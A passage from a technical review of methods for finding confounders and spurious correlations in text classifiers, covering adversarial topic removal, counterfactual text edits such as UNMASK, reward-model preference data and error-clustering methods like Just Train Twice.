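They first tested the method on essays written for the TOEFL, an English exam, by speakers of eleven languages. Each essay answered one of eight prompts. They left out each prompt in turn and used its essays as the out-of-domain test.

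| Method, TOEFL essays | Same prompts | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 62.0% | 58.3% |
| Adversaries, log-odds topics | 61.9% | 60.4% |
| Adversaries, LDA topics | 59.1% | 50.1% |
| Linear classifier on style features | 55.3% | 50.9% |
| Gradient reversal, log-odds topics | 12.7% | 13.6% |

Gradient reversal is an older method that trains the encoder and a single adversary together. It reverses the sign of the adversary's training signal before the signal reaches the encoder. Here it scored only slightly better than the 9.1% expected from guessing.

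The log-odds version gained 2.1 points over the ordinary classifier on new prompts and lost almost nothing on the old ones. The LDA version, with 50 topics, did much worse on new prompts than the ordinary classifier. Kumar and colleagues had warned that LDA topics miss some topical information and can include words that are useful evidence of a writer's native language. Removing the topics may therefore have removed some of that evidence while leaving part of the confounder in place.

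The results on Reddit, where the ordinary classifier had a much bigger problem with place names, were less favourable:

| Reddit test posts | Ordinary classifier | Retrained on masked posts | Adversaries, log-odds topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| European forums | 52.5% | | 48.8% |
| European forums, top 20 masked | 32.8% | 38.7% | 38.7% |
| Other forums | 25.7% | | 22.9% |
| Other forums, top 20 masked | 21.0% | 21.9% | 21.6% |

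On the other forums, the adversarial classifier was 2.8 points less accurate than the ordinary one. With the top words masked, the two were about equally accurate on those forums, so the ordinary classifier's advantage seems to come mostly from place names. People apparently mention their own country on unrelated forums too, only less often, so using place names doesn't lower a classifier's accuracy there.

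Adversarial training reduced the dependence on place names. Masking the top 20 words on the European forums lowered the adversarial classifier's accuracy by 10.1 points, compared with 19.7 for the ordinary one. But masking the words and retraining, which is far simpler, gave about the same accuracy on masked posts.

Kumar and colleagues also looked at which words influenced the classifiers most. When they ranked words by attention (the weight a network gives each word when combining them), the ordinary classifier's top words were all names of places, peoples and languages, while the adversarial classifier's were function words such as "the", "in" and "to". When they ranked words by how much small changes in each word's input affected the predicted probability, "greece", "romania", "france" and "finland" were still among the adversarial classifier's top words.

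### Topics that change after training

Another way to find suspicious topics is to compare the training data with the texts the classifier will later be used on. Landeiro and Culotta noted in *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift* that a confounder does little harm to accuracy unless its influence changes after training, as in the earlier example of gender and location.

In that line of research, the analyst had to know the confounder already. Landeiro, Tran and Culotta (2019) removed this requirement in *Discovering and Controlling for Latent Confounds in Text Classification*. They used a neural topic model to find potential confounders that differed between training and test data, then adversarial training to make the classifier ignore them. The method did better than a leading technique for adapting classifiers to new data and was competitive with methods given the confounder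 in advance.

This search is more selective than collecting every word that predicts the label, because it excludes topics that are equally common and equally predictive in both data sets. It also requires some of the later texts. Without their labels, an analyst can see that a topic has become more common but not that its link to the label has changed. Suppose 80% of positive training texts and 20% of negative ones are about films, and these figures are swapped in the later texts. If the labels are balanced, half of all texts are about films in both data sets. The topic's overall share stays the same, but a classifier that relied on it would be wrong about most of the later texts.

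### Sorting spurious words from genuine ones

Kumar and colleagues could treat the top-scoring words as confounders because almost all of them happened to be place names. On film reviews, the top words would include "masterpiece" and "boring", which do express an opinion. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, tried to separate such words from confounders automatically. One of their examples of a confounder is "Spielberg", which predicts a positive review because many Spielberg films are well liked, although the name itself expresses no opinion.

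They began with a word-count classifier and took the words to which it gave the most weight. For each sentence containing such a word, they looked for the most similar sentence without it. To measure similarity, they removed the word and compared the five words on either side, using representations from BERT. With labels of +1 and −1, the estimated effect of a word that occurs in N sentences is

τ = (1/N) Σ (y − y*)

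where y is the label of the original sentence and y* that of its match. "It's refreshing to see a movie that" matched "it's rare to see a movie that", which came from a negative review. A phrase about the direction of Spielberg matched one about the direction of somebody called Kevin, and both were positive. If "refreshing" occurred in ten positive sentences and seven of their matches were negative, τ would be 1.4. If only two of the matches for "Spielberg" were negative, its τ would be 0.4.

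The estimate τ is unreliable when no close match exists. Some spurious and genuine words had very similar values of τ but differed in how close their matches were. Wang and Culotta therefore trained a second classifier on words that people had marked as spurious or genuine, using τ, several measures of match quality and some other features as inputs.

| Data | Marked spurious | Marked genuine | AUROC | AUROC when trained on the other data set for the task |
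|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 90 | 174 | 0.776 | 0.741 |
| Kindle reviews | 119 | 100 | 0.657 | 0.699 |
| Toxic comments | 40 | 73 | 0.823 | 0.726 |
| Toxic tweets | 72 | 45 | 0.686 | 0.744 |

The ranking is useful but far from reliable enough to justify deleting words without checking them. The transfer results suggest that someone could mark a few hundred words once and reuse the classifier on similar data. People judged 392 of these 713 strongly predictive words to be genuine, so assuming that every such word is a confounder would have been wrong more than half the time.

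Removing the words ranked most likely to be spurious helped on sentences where they pointed to the wrong label, such as negative sentences containing "Spielberg". AUROC on those sentences rose by up to 20% for film reviews and 30% for Kindle reviews. It fell by about 20% on sentences where the words had pointed to the right label. There were more sentences of this second kind, so overall performance declined.

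Later work still focused on words but used different methods. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, added automatically rewritten texts to the training data. This improved accuracy by 12% to 25% on texts that people had rewritten. Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, found that spurious correlations make unrelated words cluster together in a network's *embeddings*, the vectors it uses to represent words or texts. They used this effect to build a measure for detecting spurious words.

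### What word counts miss

These methods can only find candidate confounders that appear in the choice of individual words. LDA gives a document the same probability in any word order, and the distribution t used by Kumar and colleagues is a product that doesn't depend on order either. Their classifier read words in order, so it could use patterns that t couldn't represent, and the adversarial training didn't target those patterns. *Does Syntax Matter?* (2026) gives the example of "you made me feel loved" and "I made you feel loved", which use nearly the same words but have opposite meanings.

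A separate limit is the assumption that the most predictive words are confounders, which can be wrong for some words even when it holds for most. The German list in the Reddit study includes "also" among names such as "merkel" and "bavaria". German speakers may well use the English word differently because "also" means "so" or "therefore" in German. Such a difference would be evidence the classifier was supposed to learn from, but the method treats "also" as a confounder, just like "merkel". LDA avoids this assumption because it does not use the labels, but it therefore does not show which topics are confounders.

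Word counts lose most of a text's layout, and preparing the text for counting often removes other details. Kumar and colleagues lowercased all text and kept only the 30,000 most frequent words, which removed capitalisation and rare misspellings.

Register, meaning how formal or complex the language is, can be partly detected from word counts. *Flesch-Kincaid Readability Depends Only on the Topic Distribution in Long Texts* (Ehara, 2026) studied a readability score equal to 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59. Ehara fitted LDA to two collections of English texts, inferred topic proportions from the content words in the first half of each document, and used them to predict the score of the second half. The correlation was 0.779 in the Brown corpus, which has 500 documents of about 2,000 words, and 0.884 in the much larger written part of the British National Corpus.

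LDA makes it hard to separate register from subject because it gives each document a single set of topic proportions, which reflects genre, register and style as well as subject matter. Nothing in Ehara's data separates them. A topic of long, abstract words might be about government, or it might reflect bureaucratic writing on any subject. On the Brown corpus, the average number of syllables per content word predicted the score as well as the topics did, with a correlation of 0.784. The topics captured word length much better than sentence length, with correlations of 0.833 and 0.552. Measuring register directly would work better, but only an analyst who already suspects it would know to do so.

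A writer's intent may not affect the words they use. If a lie detector's training data contain the same statements under instructions to lie and to tell the truth, neither word counts nor topic proportions can distinguish the two conditions.

### Newer topic models

Many later topic models use neural networks and pretrained embeddings, but they may still rely on word counts. Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2025), in *Model Directions, Not Words*, point out that probabilistic neural topic models still model how word counts are generated, and that others still present their topics as lists of words. A topic that captured sarcasm would be hard to recognise from such a list.

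Models that group whole sentences by their embeddings can take word order into account. *vMF Sentence LDA* (2026) reports a topic in arts articles from the *New York Times* that corresponded to the gender of the person mentioned rather than to a subject. Its most representative words were "her", "she" and "actress", so a word count would have found it too. Several other topics had no evident subject in their word lists, and their sentences were only loosely grouped. These topics could reflect a property that the word lists don't show, or no shared property.

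Zheng and colleagues replaced the words in topic models with dictionary features from the language model Gemma 2. For each document, they counted the tokens (words or pieces of words) on which each feature was strongly active, then ran LDA and two other topic models on these counts. Features respond to words in context, so two texts with the same words can have different counts. Each topic gets its name from automatic descriptions of its features, which can refer to style or tone. On summaries of US bills and on Wikipedia articles, over 70% of the resulting topics had a correlation of at least 0.5 with an ordinary LDA topic across documents, but almost none did on poems or short emotional comments. Internet newsgroup posts fell in between, which Zheng and colleagues think is because the new topics capture stylistic qualities such as argumentation.

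This partly relaxes the limits on word order and register. Before the topics were fitted, a language model filtered out features it labeled irrelevant to them, including low-level grammatical ones. If missing articles ("a" or "the") were the confounder in a sentiment classifier, this step could delete the evidence. The study also judged topics by how well they described documents and steered generated text, not by whether they expose what a classifier relies on.

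*Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (Girrbach and Akata, 2025) derives the training objective of a sparse autoencoder from a topic model for embeddings, and *Beyond Top Words* (2026) builds topics from a sparse autoencoder trained on document embeddings. If the two methods are so closely related, the main advantage of dictionary features over LDA topics may be their richer input, since an embedding can hold information that word counts discard.

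Some topic models, such as those in *Multi-environment Topic Models* (2024), can separate subject from source or style when each document is labeled with these properties. Because someone must identify and record the properties in advance, these models can't find confounders that nobody has thought of. Better embeddings don't help with the lie-detection data either if the topic model embeds only the statements. To find a difference, the topic model would need the activations that the language model produced after reading the instruction.

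## Patterns proposed by a language model and tested by editing texts

If "never", "nothing" and "not" all predict a contradiction, a reader can recognise the pattern as negation. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) used language models to find and test such descriptions. GPT-3 was prompted with five texts from each of two groups and completed a sentence about how the groups differed. Repeating this with different samples produced 60 candidate descriptions. For each description, a second model, UnifiedQA, picked the better-fitting text in 400 random pairs, each with one text from each group. The score works like AUROC, with 0.5 for a description that fits both groups equally well.

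The test used 54 classification data sets that already had human descriptions. A smaller GPT-3 with no extra training and no second model came close to the human description 7% of the time, and the best version did so 76% of the time. In MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs labelled for whether one follows from the other, the method described the contradictions as "contains a negative statement". In a collection of text messages, it found that spam contained more hyperlinks.

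Zhong and colleagues tested whether a spam classifier relied on links. They took ten of their own research messages that contained links and gave them to a RoBERTa model that was 99% accurate on the collection. The model marked all ten as spam, but none after the links were removed. Ten messages is a small sample, but the edit isolates the effect of links unusually well, because deleting a link doesn't change whether a message is spam.

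Another result came from a data set that several research groups had used to test whether models can tell subjective from objective sentences. The proposed descriptions were "is a quote from a film review" and "is a plot summary of a film", and the data set's creators had collected the sentences from those two sources. A word list would have contained many clues to these sources, but someone would have had to work out what the clues had in common.

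Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, also told the language model what the user wanted to know. They tested this on artificial pairs of text collections that differed in a known way relevant to the goal and in a more obvious way, such as language, which counted as a wrong answer. GPT-4 found the right answer 27% of the time with the goal and a checking model, and 5% of the time with neither. Stating a goal is less helpful to someone looking for an unnamed confounder, because the more obvious difference may be the confounder.

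The 2023 system could describe properties such as tone. Zhong and colleagues compared two inference models, one trained on MNLI and the other on SNLI, a collection of image captions. Among the MNLI examples that only one model got right, those the SNLI model got right were more often informal. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the MNLI model was better at informal text because MNLI covers more genres, but that would predict the opposite pattern. The difference between the two groups of texts doesn't establish that informality caused the errors.

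Descriptions in ordinary language also need a judge to decide which texts they fit. UnifiedQA was less reliable than a simple rule at detecting links in messages. Ravuru and Srivastava later found that three newer language models agreed with code on simple patterns between 79% and 94% of the time. Agreement was lowest on patterns that combined two conditions.

### Candidates written as code

For this reason, Ravuru and Srivastava's method, UNMASK, requires the language model to write every candidate as a line of Python that evaluates to true or false for any text. They gave GPT-4o 5,000 sentence pairs from MNLI in batches of 40, without the labels, and asked for up to five surface patterns per batch. This produced 625 candidates. Qwen3-32B then checked whether the code matched its description, and GPT-4o rewrote the code if it didn't. Removing duplicates and code that still failed left 172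 patterns.

Code can express relations that word counts don't capture, such as whether one sentence is more than 1.5 times as long as the other, and it gives the same answer every time. But it matches text literally. For example, the negation test looks for lower-case words from a list, separated by spaces, so it misses "No" at the start of a sentence, "never" before a comma, and "cannot", which is not on the list.

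UNMASK next looks for patterns that predict a label. For each pattern and label, it counts the texts that have both, only the pattern, only the label, or neither. *Fisher's exact test* then gives the probability of an association at least this strong if the pattern and label were unrelated. Suppose 10 of 20 sentence pairs are contradictions, and a pattern appears in five pairs, all of them contradictions. There are 15,504 ways to choose five pairs from 20, and 252 of them contain only contradictions, so this would happen by chance 1.6% of the time.

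With 172 patterns and three labels, there are 516 tests. If no pattern had any real association with a label, about 26 tests would still fall below the usual threshold of 0.05. UNMASK therefore uses the *Benjamini–Hochberg correction*, which controls the false discovery rate, meaning the expected share of accepted findings that are false. The procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank k for which

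P₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k/m) α

where α is the chosen rate. It accepts the k findings with the smallest p-values.

If five tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.022, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.30, and α is 0.05, their thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The largest p-value within its threshold is 0.028, so the procedure accepts the first three, even though 0.022 is above its own threshold of 0.02. The stricter Bonferroni correction, which limits the chance of even one false finding, would use a threshold of 0.01 for every test and accept only the first.

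Zhong and colleagues applied the same procedure in 2023 to 21 hand-picked descriptions, with a false discovery rate of 10%. It accepted 13, of which about one would be false on average.

According to *Multiple testing* (2026), a guide to these methods, the guarantee holds when the p-values of the false candidates are independent, and under some kinds of dependence. *False discovery rate control with compound p-values* (2025) warns that the rate can be substantially worse when the dependence is not positive. Many of UNMASK's patterns overlap. Each is also tested against all three labels, and a pattern that is unusually common under one label must be unusually rare under another. The tests are therefore not independent, and it is unclear whether the guarantee applies to them. False findings become a bigger problem when a search covers thousands of dictionary features.

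As a second safeguard, Ravuru and Srivastava used 70% of the examples to find associations and required each one to be significant again in the remaining 30%, with an odds ratio of at least 1.5 both times. The odds ratio is the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. GPT-4o had seen the held-out texts but not their labels, so it could not have fitted its candidate patterns to those labels.

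They then dropped any pattern that appeared in more than 90% of the texts with its label, or that predicted the label correctly less than 35% of the time. From the rest, they kept the ten that scored best on a combination of odds ratio, coverage and precision. One of these, "more than two words in common", appeared in 88.5% of the texts with its label and predicted the label correctly 39% of the time. Slightly stricter cutoffs would have removed it, but it later had the largest measured effect on BERT of the ten.

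### From correlation to edited texts

UNMASK first screens the patterns with disambiguating examples already in the training data. If negation predicts a contradiction, these are sentence pairs that contain negation but are not contradictions. A classifier that relies on negation should wrongly answer "contradiction" more often on these pairs than on pairs without negation. All ten patterns passed this screen on both BERT and RoBERTa. Passing is weak evidence that the classifier relies on a pattern, because texts with negation may differ from the others in other ways.

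The main test edits the text. GPT-4o rewrites a sentence pair to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern has gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new pair without being told what the label should be. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback. For each accepted edit, the change in the classifier's probability for the associated label is

Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text)

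A pattern counts as confirmed if the edits cause an average fall of more than three percentage points and a paired t-test gives a p-value below 0.01. The t-test divides the average change by its standard error, so the p-value also depends on how consistent the changes are and how many edits there are.

In the table, "entailment" means that the second sentence follows from the first, and "neutral" means that it neither follows nor contradicts.

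| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Edited examples | Change on BERT, points | Confirmed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | Both |
| Over half the words in common | Entailment | 3.18 | 188 | −13.2 | Both |
| Shared words over 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 3.08 | 141 | −11.4 | Both |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | Both |
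| Word such as "never" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | 152 | −8.6 | Both |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | Both |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "There" or "is", then "no" | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "And" or "but", then "never" or "always" | Contradiction | 3.35 | 75 | −6.7 | BERT |
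| "Always" or "every", then "never" or "no" | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | Neither |

The test confirmed nine of the ten patterns on BERT and six on RoBERTa. The only pattern it confirmed on neither model had the strongest correlation in the data, with an odds ratio of 10. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a high odds ratio does not guarantee that a model uses the pattern. That is true in general, but this example is poor evidence for it, because BERT may well use this pattern. The average fall on BERT was 7.4 points, more than for two patterns that passed. The pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so there were 27 edited examples, which gave the test about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of that size. With 78 examples and the same average and spread, the pattern would have passed.

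The difference between BERT and RoBERTa is better supported. For the three patterns that only BERT used, RoBERTa's probabilities on the same edited texts changed by less than three points in all three training runs. Counting words in the training data could not have revealed this difference, because both models learned from the same data.

The patterns were not new. Researchers had published papers on MNLI's word-overlap and negation problems years before GPT-4o existed, and its training data very likely included some of those papers. Finding these patterns again shows that the procedure works when the right candidate is available, but it is weaker evidence of how often GPT-4o would propose a confounder that nobody has described. When the search was rerun with an open model, gpt-oss-120b, the model proposed nine of the same ten patterns, but it may have been trained on the same papers.

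### Words of praise and words of abuse

Ravuru and Srivastava used sentiment as a check on the editing test. Their search found ten groups of words, such as "superb" and "excellent" or "stupid" and "crap", in each of two film-review data sets, SST-2 and IMDB. Five groups in SST-2 and eight in IMDB occurred often enough to test. None passed, and the average change was only 0.26 points in SST-2 and 0.67 in IMDB.

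They expected this, because such words express the opinion the classifier is supposed to detect. They also say at one point that the models have learned to ignore these words, but that doesn't follow. An edited review must still be negative without "terrible", so other words must express the opinion. A classifier that relied heavily on "terrible" could still use those words to give the right answer. IMDB reviews also average 231 words, so one word may make little difference.

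The test had a different result on toxic comments for words with a similar role. CivilComments is a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, with separate labels for mentions of eight identity groups. UNMASK found ten patterns there without using the identity labels. Six of the patterns contained identity terms, and together they covered every group except "male" and "female". The test confirmed all ten patterns on both BERT and RoBERTa.

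Insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect of any pattern. Removing them lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 66.8 points. But an insult is evidence of toxicity, much as "terrible" is evidence of a bad review, so the editing test does not separate confounders from evidence the classifier should use.

### Using the patterns to correct a classifier

Each pattern is a line of code, so running it on the whole training set splits the examples under each label into those with the pattern and those without it. Ravuru and Srivastava took equal numbers of examples from each of these groups and retrained only the last layer of BERT on them. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. Kirichenko and colleagues had earlier reached a worst-group accuracy of 70.1% using groups labelled by hand.

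The same retraining worked less well when simpler methods were used to find patterns. One method ranks single words by pointwise mutual information, log[p(w, y) / p(w)p(y)], which is high when word w and label y occur together more often than their separate frequencies would predict. Its top ten words were all insults. Groups based on these words gave 64.8%, or 68.2% when the words were first filtered with UNMASK's statistical tests. GPT-4o's candidates gave 65.1% without those tests, so the filtering mattered as much as the language model.

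The editing test added less. Using all ten patterns gave 70.7%, and leaving out the one that failed a stricter version of the test on BERT gave 71.8%. Results varied by two or three points between training runs, so the 1.1-point gain could be noise.

The single words did better with a different correction method, a *product of experts*, which combines the main classifier with a small one that sees only the suspicious patterns, so that the main classifier gains less from learning them. Accuracy on the worst combination of identity and label was 69.3% with the top ten words and 66.0% with UNMASK's patterns. For all eight identity groups, UNMASK was more accurate on non-toxic comments and less accurate on toxic ones. It seems to have weakened the link between identity and toxicity so much that the classifier missed more toxic comments. Average accuracy over the 16 combinations differed by at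 most 0.6 points between the two sets of patterns, so their ranking depended mostly on which combination was worst.

### Length, lists and headings in preference data

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the search on RewardBench2, which tests *reward models*. These networks score a language model's responses, and developers use the scores in training. Each test case has a prompt and responses marked as chosen or rejected.

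In the part that tests whether responses stay on topic, responses were more often rejected if they had more than 300 words (odds ratio 6.4) or more than three bullet points (odds ratio 6.1). In the part on factual accuracy, responses with section headings were more often chosen (odds ratio 2.8). Mathematics answers were more often chosen if they contained the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" (odds ratio 22.7). In the part on following precise instructions, the search tested 95 candidate patterns and found none that were significant.

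*Beyond Rubrics* (2026) describes RewardBench2 as having three rejected responses for each chosen one, outside a special section on ties, so a random response is rejected 75% of the time. The 82% rejection rate for long responses is only 7 percentage points above that baseline. Headings show a larger difference, since 47% of the responses with them were chosen, 22 points above the 25% baseline.

The pattern in length may come from how the responses were generated. *RewardBench 2* (2025) produced the rejected responses in its on-topic section by giving models altered versions of the prompt, while the chosen response came from the original prompt. Any trait that the altered prompts encouraged would then predict rejection.

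Ravuru and Srivastava describe the results as recovering known biases of reward models, but they did not test a reward model here. The long responses were mostly the rejected ones, whereas the usual worry is that reward models favour long responses. Some patterns also belong to the target concept. In the safety section, every response that matched a pattern for refusing to reveal personal information was chosen, and refusing may have been correct.

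*RewardExplainer* (2026) tested a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B. It started from 50 pairs of responses that the model had scored, proposed reasons for the scores, and filtered those reasons using counterfactual edits, which left six candidate biases. It then rewrote rejected responses to contain one of these biases and retrained the reward model on them. Other researchers have searched preference data with dictionary features.

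### Side effects of an edit

When an edit changes a classifier's output, the cause may be unclear because the edit may have changed several things at once. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *RATE* by testing whether a reward model responds to a film review starting with a vowel, which should not matter. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. When they asked GPT-4o to rewrite those reviews to start with a consonant and change nothing else, it also corrected the typos. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which made starting with a vowel appear to lower the score by two points.

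Their solution was to rewrite the text a second time, restoring the original property, and compare the two rewrites. The review that started with a vowel again still had no typos, and its score stayed at −5.6. For a text y that originally has the property, the estimate is

δ = R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

where R is the score and Re(y, w) is a rewrite of y with the property absent (w = 0) or present (w = 1). Averaged over the reviews, the estimated effect stayed near zero however many typos the researchers added, while the estimate from a single rewrite became increasingly wrong. The method assumes that side effects are equally likely in both directions and that their influence on the score does not depend on the property. These assumptions suit typo correction. They may fail for negation, because removing "not" from a sentence while keeping its meaning requires different changes from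 putting it in.

UNMASK compares a single rewrite with the original, so it is open to this problem. It also starts from training texts that have the label associated with the pattern. A classifier is usually right about such texts and often very confident, so nearly any edit could lower the probability it gives that label. Making similar edits that leave the pattern in place would be a useful control. It is somewhat reassuring that RoBERTa barely reacted to many of the edits that affected BERT, and that the changes on sentiment were tiny.

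Some edits also change the correct label. A human reviewer audited 100 accepted edits and found that the label still held for 45 of 50 on MNLI and 49 of 50 on CivilComments. At MNLI's 10% error rate, even a perfect classifier could show an average change of −10 points, if its probability for the original label correctly fell from 100% to zero on the mislabeled edits. That is larger than several of the changes in the MNLI table. The actual effect of these errors is probably smaller, because the five MNLI failures were borderline cases, such as "never" becoming "rarely". On CivilComments, one error in 50 could not explain falls of 24 to 67 points.

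Ravuru and Srivastava accept that those large falls are upper bounds on what each pattern contributes. When several patterns occur in the same text, UNMASK removes them together by default and assigns the whole change to each. If a comment contains a racial term, an insult and frequent use of "you", and removing all three lowers the probability by 50 points, each pattern gets a change of −50. When they removed one pattern at a time on CivilComments, nine of the ten still passed on BERT, and only interjections failed.

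An edit can also remove too little. In one example, the second of two sentences about temples in Nepal says that no temples may take the pagoda form because "no one knows this construction style". GPT-4o had been told not to replace the listed words with synonyms, but it changed the sentence to say that temples "cannot" take that form because the style is "unknown". The code recorded four patterns as removed, including negation, although the sentence is as negative as before. A classifier that relied on negation in general would still have detected it, and the test would have underestimated the classifier's reliance on it.

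### Properties that code cannot express

Ravuru and Srivastava say their method cannot find topic, style and more abstract shortcuts, because nobody can write them as an exact test on the text. Editing texts does not require such a test. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested concepts described in ordinary language on seven language models that made yes-or-no decisions about job applicants, loans and university admissions. They found that writing formality and English proficiency, among other things, influenced the decisions.

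For each concept, a language model wrote one instruction for adding it to an application and another for removing it. Both versions were therefore edited, which should cancel some of the side effects that Reber and colleagues describe. Another model rejected concepts whose edits seemed to change something else. The researchers then counted the applications whose two versions received different decisions. McNemar's test checks whether acceptances with the concept outnumber acceptances without it by more than chance would explain. On 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher when the applicant belonged to a minority religion.

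Arcuschin and colleagues looked for influences missing from the models' written reasoning, so their results leave out any concept that often appeared there as a reason. The search was also limited to properties that a language model proposed. That model was given 30 applications for each task, without the decisions, and listed properties that might plausibly matter. The search may therefore have missed influences that seemed implausible or were rare in those 30 applications.

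## Clusters in errors and in internal activations

Editing tests can only check patterns that a person or a language model has already proposed. Another approach is to look for clusters in the cases a trained classifier gets wrong, in its activations, or in the parts of the input it responds to. This approach doesn't need a list of candidates, but someone has to work out what the members of each cluster have in common.

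### Source tags on horse photographs

The classic example is *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which compared two image classifiers trained on 9,963 photographs in 20 categories. One was a neural network and the other was an older type based on Fisher vectors, which are statistical summaries of an image. Both scored well on horses.

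To see what each classifier relied on, they used layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output among the pixels so that the shares add up to the whole. It works backwards through the classifier:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σᵢ zᵢⱼ) Rⱼ

Here R is a unit's share of the output and zᵢⱼ is what unit i contributed to unit j. If a unit with a share of 6 received contributions of 2 and 1 from two units, those two units get shares of 4 and 2. The pixels' shares form a heatmap of the photograph.

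The neural network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, while the older classifier's often highlighted the lower left corner, because about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag there naming their source. Cutting out the tag made the older classifier much less confident that a photograph showed a horse, but hardly affected the neural network. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's prediction from car to horse.

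People found the tag by inspecting individual heatmaps, which is slow. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore shrank all the heatmaps for a category to the same size and grouped similar ones with spectral clustering, a method that also indicates how many distinct groups there are. The horse heatmaps fell into four groups: horses with riders, tags on upright pictures, tags on wide pictures, and hurdles or other riding equipment. For aeroplanes, the clustering revealed that the neural network was using the padding that made each picture square, which manual inspection had missed. This padding was mostly plain blue on aeroplane pictures, and changing it strongly affected the network's predictions.

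Tags and padding are easy to cluster because they appear in roughly the same place in each text. A final full stop would also be easy to cluster if the texts were aligned at their ends. An informal tone would be harder because it is spread over different words in every text.

### Just Train Twice

Many later methods start from the classifier's errors. A network that judges birds by their background will tend to misclassify waterbirds on land, so its errors should include many disambiguating examples. Just Train Twice (JTT), which Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Just Train Twice*, uses this in three steps:

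1. Train a network in the ordinary way, but stop after T passes through the data, before it has memorised the exceptions.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies, called the error set E.
3. Train a new network on all the data, counting each example in E λ times.

The second network minimises

λ Σ ℓ(x, y) over E + Σ ℓ(x, y) over all other examples

where ℓ is the loss on one example. The table compares JTT with ordinary training and with group DRO, a method that is given every training example's group and minimises the loss on the worst one. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair, and few of the blond people are men.

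| Data | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary | JTT | Group DRO | Worst group's share of training data | Its share of the error set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% | 1.2% | 19.1% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% | 0.9% | 9.4% |
| MNLI | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% | 0.9% | 7.8% |

On average, JTT closed three quarters of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO, but the results on text are less impressive. JTT closed about half the gap on MNLI. On CivilComments, just balancing the toxic and non-toxic comments works about as well as group DRO, so JTT's gain there may have little to do with finding a confounder.

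The error sets would also be hard to interpret. On MNLI, the worst group was neutral sentence pairs containing a negation. The error set included 67.1% of these pairs, but they made up only 2.2% of the set, which means it contained about 30% of all the training pairs. On Waterbirds, waterbirds on water were 2.4 times as common in the error set as in the training data, even though their background predicts the correct label. Liu and colleagues think this is because waterbirds are rare in the data. Removing these pictures from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy by six points, so they helped training, but they would mislead anyone searching the errors for confounders.

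JTT also needs some group labels, because Liu and colleagues chose T and λ by worst-group accuracy on a smaller labelled set. When they used average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA. Ordinary training scored higher on both datasets, but Liu and colleagues had used group labels to tune it.

The stopping point matters because networks eventually fit the exceptions. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traces this memorisation to a small set of neurons that matter for the minority examples in training and hardly affect the rest. Ravuru and Srivastava left JTT out of their CivilComments comparison because BERT's error rate of about 3% was too low for JTT to work, although Liu and colleagues' figures imply an error set of about 11% of the same training data. XRM, which Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues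 describe in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026), avoids the problem of memorised exceptions by training two networks on separate halves of the data and using each one's confident mistakes on the half it has not seen.

### When the evaluation data share the confounder

Unseen data help reveal a confounder only if they contain examples where the confounder and the label don't go together. The horse classifier did well on test photographs because they had the same source tags. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports the same problem in image classifiers chosen by validation accuracy. These classifiers scored well on validation data that shared the confounder but consistently badly on the minority groups.

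Garg and colleagues give a formula for how much the errors reveal. If the confounder matches the label in a share ρ of cases, and the classifier follows the confounder in all but a share ε, then the exceptions' share of the errors is

(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)]

The table applies this to 100,000 evaluation texts and a detector of machine-written text that follows the final full stop 98% of the time.

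| Full stop matches author | Exceptions | Errors on exceptions | Other errors | Exceptions' share of errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5,000 | 4,900 | 1,900 | 72% | 93.2% |
| 99% | 1,000 | 980 | 1,980 | 33% | 97.0% |
| 99.9% | 100 | 98 | 1,998 | 5% | 97.9% |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 2,000 | 0% | 98.0% |

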